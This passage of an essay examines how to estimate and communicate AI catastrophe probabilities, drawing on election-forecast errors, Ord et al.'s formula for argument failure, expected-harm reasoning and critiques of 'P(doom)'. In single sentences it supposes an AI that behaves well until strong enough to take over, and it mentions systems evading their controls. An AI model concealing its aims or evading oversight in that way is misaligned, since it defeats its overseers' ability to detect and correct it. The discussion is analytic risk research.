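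The Economist's model had the opposite fault. A reader noticed that Biden won the presidency in all 13,789 of the simulations in which he won Ohio. Morris, Heidemanns and Gelman, in *How to think about extremely unlikely events*, accepted that a probability below 1 in 40,000 seemed too low for Biden to win Ohio and lose the election. They recommended adding fat tails to the error that all the states share, so that a very large miss would shift every state together. But they couldn't say how fat the tails should be. They considered chances from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10,000 for a Trump win in California, found all of them somewhat arbitrary, and called such probabilities "essentially unquantifiable with any precision".

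Biden won the election with about 52.3% of the two-party vote, which was inside The Economist's range, and he lost Ohio. So the result didn't test either model's tails.

An AI risk modeler can make FiveThirtyEight's mistake by widening the range for each step separately. As with Carlsmith's six premises, this does not change the average risk, because the model still has no single cause that could make every step go wrong at once.

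### The chance that the argument fails

A fatter tail allows for larger errors of a kind that the modeller has already thought of. It doesn't allow for a bug in the code or a false theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a simple way to include these. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

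P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

A risk report gives only the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster would have a one in a thousand chance if the argument were flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure.

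The rows below apply the formula to other estimates, using illustrative chances of failure and fallback risks (the risk if the argument fails).

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument fails | Fallback risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump wins in 2016, Princeton's 1% | 10% | 50% | 5.9% |
| The same, if Princeton had used a bell curve: 1 in 10 million | 10% | 50% | 5.0% |
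| AI catastrophe, the sceptics' 0.12% | 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| AI catastrophe, a pessimist's 90% | 20% | 10% | 74% |

The model's probabilities in the first two rows differ by a factor of 100,000, but the overall probabilities differ by less than one percentage point. Once a model's probability is far below the chance that the model is wrong, lowering it further barely changes the total. In the third row, the possibility that the model is wrong contributes about five sixths of the total. Doubt about a model also lowers very high estimates, so it doesn't automatically favour pessimists. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Anyone who holds that estimate needs to be almost as sure of the argument as of the conclusion.

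The formula works best on a model's output, such as Wang's forecast or the product of the probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises. The sceptics' 0.12% was the median of their personal judgments after eight weeks of debate, and some of them had probably already allowed for being wrong. Adding a further 10% chance of error may count the same doubt twice.

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often arguments fail. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure: a wrong theory, a model that leaves out something important,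 and a mistake in the calculation. The second kind occurred in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium.

Their main case was the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance that it would produce a kind of matter that would consume the Earth was less than two in a billion per year. If each of the argument's roughly thirty steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence, but nobody could have observed a universe in which the Earth had been destroyed. The collider ran for five years before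 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out.

Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The case shows that experts can miss a serious flaw even when the stakes are enormous, but also that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. How much the flaw matters depends on the fallback risk.

### Where the fallback number comes from

Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what the fallback risk is. For the Large Hadron Collider, they calculated that it would have to be under 0.15% if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. They thought nobody could claim a risk that low without a further argument. A critic could answer that they had no argument for a higher figure either.

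If an election forecaster's model turns out to be worthless, a reasonable fallback is to put each major-party candidate near 50%, or to use the share of past front-runners who lost. For AI, the possible fallbacks are far apart. One reader of *AI might kill everyone*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, started from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. That gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade, or about 0.0075% by 2100. Another choice is the opposing camp's estimate, which for the sceptics would be 20%. The table shows the effect of these choices.

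| Fallback risk | Overall, from 0.12% with a 10% chance of failure | Overall, from 90% with a 20% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0075% (mammal species) | 0.11% | 72% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 73% |
| 20% (the concerned camp) | 2.1% | 76% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 82% |

The low estimate changes by a factor of nearly 50, and in the first row it falls slightly instead of rising. Ord and colleagues assumed that almost any fallback would be higher than the original estimate, which is a safe assumption when that estimate is one in a billion but not when it is 0.12%. The high estimate depends mainly on how likely the argument is to fail, and much less on the fallback.

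The mammal figure is a poor fallback because no earlier mammal built machines that could outthink it. Using it assumes that AI makes no difference, which is the question in dispute. Using 20% instead treats the failure of the sceptics' argument as proof that the other side is right, when both sides' arguments could be wrong.

Forecasters can sometimes estimate the probability of a rare event from more common events, called precursors. Morris and colleagues give the example of an exactly tied election, which is too rare to count. Elections decided by fewer than 10,000 votes are common enough to count, and dividing their frequency by 10,000 gives a good estimate for a tie. Astronomers similarly use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a large one should happen. But Morris and colleagues could find no precursor for a Trump win in California. Small AI accidents would be precursors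 of a catastrophe only if both happen for the same reasons. A takeover by an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to succeed might have no precursor.

A second argument for the same conclusion also helps, if it can fail separately. The Large Hadron Collider's safety case had three lines of defence, so if black holes did not evaporate as theory predicted, another argument still limited the danger. Suppose the AI sceptics have two arguments, each with a 10% chance of failing, and the risk is 5% if both fail. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time, and the 0.12% estimate becomes 0.17%. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, both fail 5.5% of the time, and the estimate becomes 0.39%. Two common reasons for optimism are that the world usually changes slowly and people usually fix problems as they appear. Both rely on past experience, so fast AI progress could undermine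 them together.

### Expected harm

Because the expected loss is proportional to the probability, a decision-maker who is unsure of the risk should normally act on its mean. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is 3.1%. With about 8.2 billion people alive, expected deaths are about 8 million using the median and about 250 million using the mean.

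The mean is the right number for the decision, but it is also fragile, because it depends almost entirely on the part of the problem that people know least about. In this example, 97% of the mean comes from the one-in-ten chance that the risk is high. If that chance were one in a hundred, the mean would fall to 0.4%.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers relied on expected harm when he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) wrote in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians can cut the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. He took no fixed position on the size of the risk, and said that being uncertain when the stakes are so high was a reason to want more people thinking about it.

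But this calculation depends on how much the work reduces the risk, which is even harder to estimate than the risk itself. If the institute lowered the probability of extinction by a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, it would save about 800 lives in expectation. Two people could agree that the risk is 10% and still disagree by a factor of ten thousand about the institute's value.

An argument from expected harm can also seem to justify too much. In the puzzle of Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a minuscule chance of it outweighs the cost of paying. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) includes the reply that the probabilities people claim for harm from AI are very far from tiny. This reply works only if those claims deserve some trust, and several critics think they don't.

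### The case against using the numbers in policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest version of the criticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask readers to imagine the two of them predicting an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody would act on that prediction without asking for the evidence. They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI.

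Past cases can help forecasters estimate probabilities. Insurers can predict car accidents because they have records of similar drivers, and even a revolution somewhat resembles earlier ones. People have compared AI to animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these cases provide little evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

The second way is to calculate the answer from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Nobody has such a theory for technological progress or for how governments behave. That leaves personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, a high estimate among the AI experts was at least a hundred times a low one among the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anybody might offer.

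A good record on other questions might justify trusting a forecaster's judgment, but they doubt that it can for rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another is equally good but never goes below 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, it takes about a trillion questions for the Brier score to show reliably which is better. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 would be enough if they answered the same ones, which is still far more than any forecaster will answer. But the example concerns people who say 1% when the true probability is lower. It doesn't show that records are useless for judging someone who says 10%, since events with a 10% chance happen often enough to test such forecasts.

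They also suggest that the logarithmic score pushes forecasters upward, because the penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that happens is infinite. An unsure forecaster would then report the top of their range. But the best report under that score is the forecaster's mean. A forecaster who considers 0.1% and 10% equally likely to be right should report about 5%, which looks high beside the lower figure but is the right number for estimating expected harm.

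Their political argument is stronger than their argument about scores. Governments have to justify restrictions to the people they restrict, and a rule against publishing powerful AI models would apply to particular companies and researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor think those people could not be expected to accept "the forecasters said 10%" as a justification. They don't object to such forecasts in research and accept that companies may find them useful.

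The usual reply is that governments can't avoid the question. *Big Bang, Low Bar* cites the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger before it exploded in 1986, though they had no large statistical trials to support them. It argues from this that officials often have to work with rough and contested probabilities drawn from expert opinion, because doing nothing is also a choice. In the earlier safeguard example, a government that refuses to pay 1% of what a catastrophe would destroy is acting as if the risk were below 1%, and it has no better evidence for that figure than Hubinger has for 10%.

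This reply shows that ignoring the estimates isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular estimate is good enough to justify a costly law. If critics are right that nobody can tell 10% from 0.1%, a policy has to be justified across that whole range or on other grounds, such as evidence that current systems evade their controls.

### The autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026, Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted his estimate of over 10% within a decade on X. The figure drew wide attention to an argument specialists had been having for years. The next day, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) listed estimates of 99.99% from Yampolskiy, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said 10% to 20% in August, and added that anyone giving such a number was "really just making a wild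 guess".

Critics objected mainly to the impression the percentage gave. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that the public would take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has seen an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, also thought the number made the claim sound scientific. Such figures change easily in retelling. Shendruk's article changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which raises the implied yearly risk from about 1% to about 3%.

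The economist Tim Harford took a different approach in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), asking what a sensible estimate would look like. Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work for human extinction. Harford saw more promise in a project that Tetlock has joined, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast disasters of several sizes, starting with a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

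Harford also doubted that an accurate number would be enough. He retold the story of a mainframe maker whose planners forecast world demand for computing power but did not consider whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. A government could similarly have an accurate probability of doom and still have no idea what to prevent.

A report of a gut feeling can still be useful. If Hubinger had said that extinction was "unlikely but quite possible", some listeners would have heard 1% and others 40%. Gelman and colleagues cite research showing that people attach very different probabilities to words such as "probable" and "nearly certain". Saying 10% at least gave others a specific figure to dispute. *AI might kill everyone* put the chance of doom at only a few percent and still argued that people should donate money and change careers, so the case for acting didn't depend on Hubinger's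 10% being right.

*Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) explains why this defence doesn't satisfy the public. Most percentages people hear from experts, such as the chance of rain or the risk of an operation, come from a procedure. If a financial adviser told a client they had a 0.05% chance of losing everything and later admitted to guessing, the client would be angry, even if the guess was sincere.

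### How readers took the 2016 percentages

Readers misunderstood election forecasts even though the forecasts came from a procedure. During the 2016 campaign, Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen showed some people Clinton's probability of winning and others her expected share of the vote. Those who saw the probability thought on average that she would get 60.5% of the vote, when her forecast share was 52.6%. Those who saw the vote share underestimated her chance of winning.

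Both groups had trouble because a small lead can mean a high probability of winning. In an example from Gelman's *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), a candidate with 52% and a standard error of 2 points has an 84% chance of winning the vote, though reporters would traditionally call the race a statistical tie. Readers used to polls may also mistake a 60% chance of winning for 60% of the vote, which would be a landslide.

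In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) reported experiments suggesting that probability forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them, and lowered turnout. They raised the possibility that the forecasts had hurt Clinton, since they were most prominent in media with liberal audiences. Silver called the work fatally flawed and said people in the experiment were underconfident. Gelman looked for evidence of underconfidence and found none.

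The effect of forecasts on turnout remains unsettled. Urminsky and Shen found no significant effect on people's intention to vote among 854 participants (p = 0.13). Westwood and his co-authors found none in their survey either, but 93% of those respondents said they would vote, which left little room for a difference. Voting did drop in a game where it had a cost. Gelman was sceptical that a forecast could move many voters but thought that moving a few could matter in a close election.

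Readers of AI risk estimates may also treat a small probability as zero, as many people did with Trump's 15% in 2016 when they took Clinton's 85% as certain. Gelman and colleagues note that readers are tempted to ignore low probabilities, and suggest that frequencies such as "1 in 10" make them harder to dismiss. But frequencies can change the estimates people give, as the far lower answers in Karger's "1 in X" experiment showed.

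Percentages can also look more exact than they are. In a simple version of The Economist's 2020 forecast, lowering Biden's expected vote by half a point cut his chance of winning from 87.5% to 81.6%, so the digit after the decimal point was meaningless. Readers could work this out because the forecast included an expected vote and a margin of error, but Hubinger's 10% came without comparable figures.
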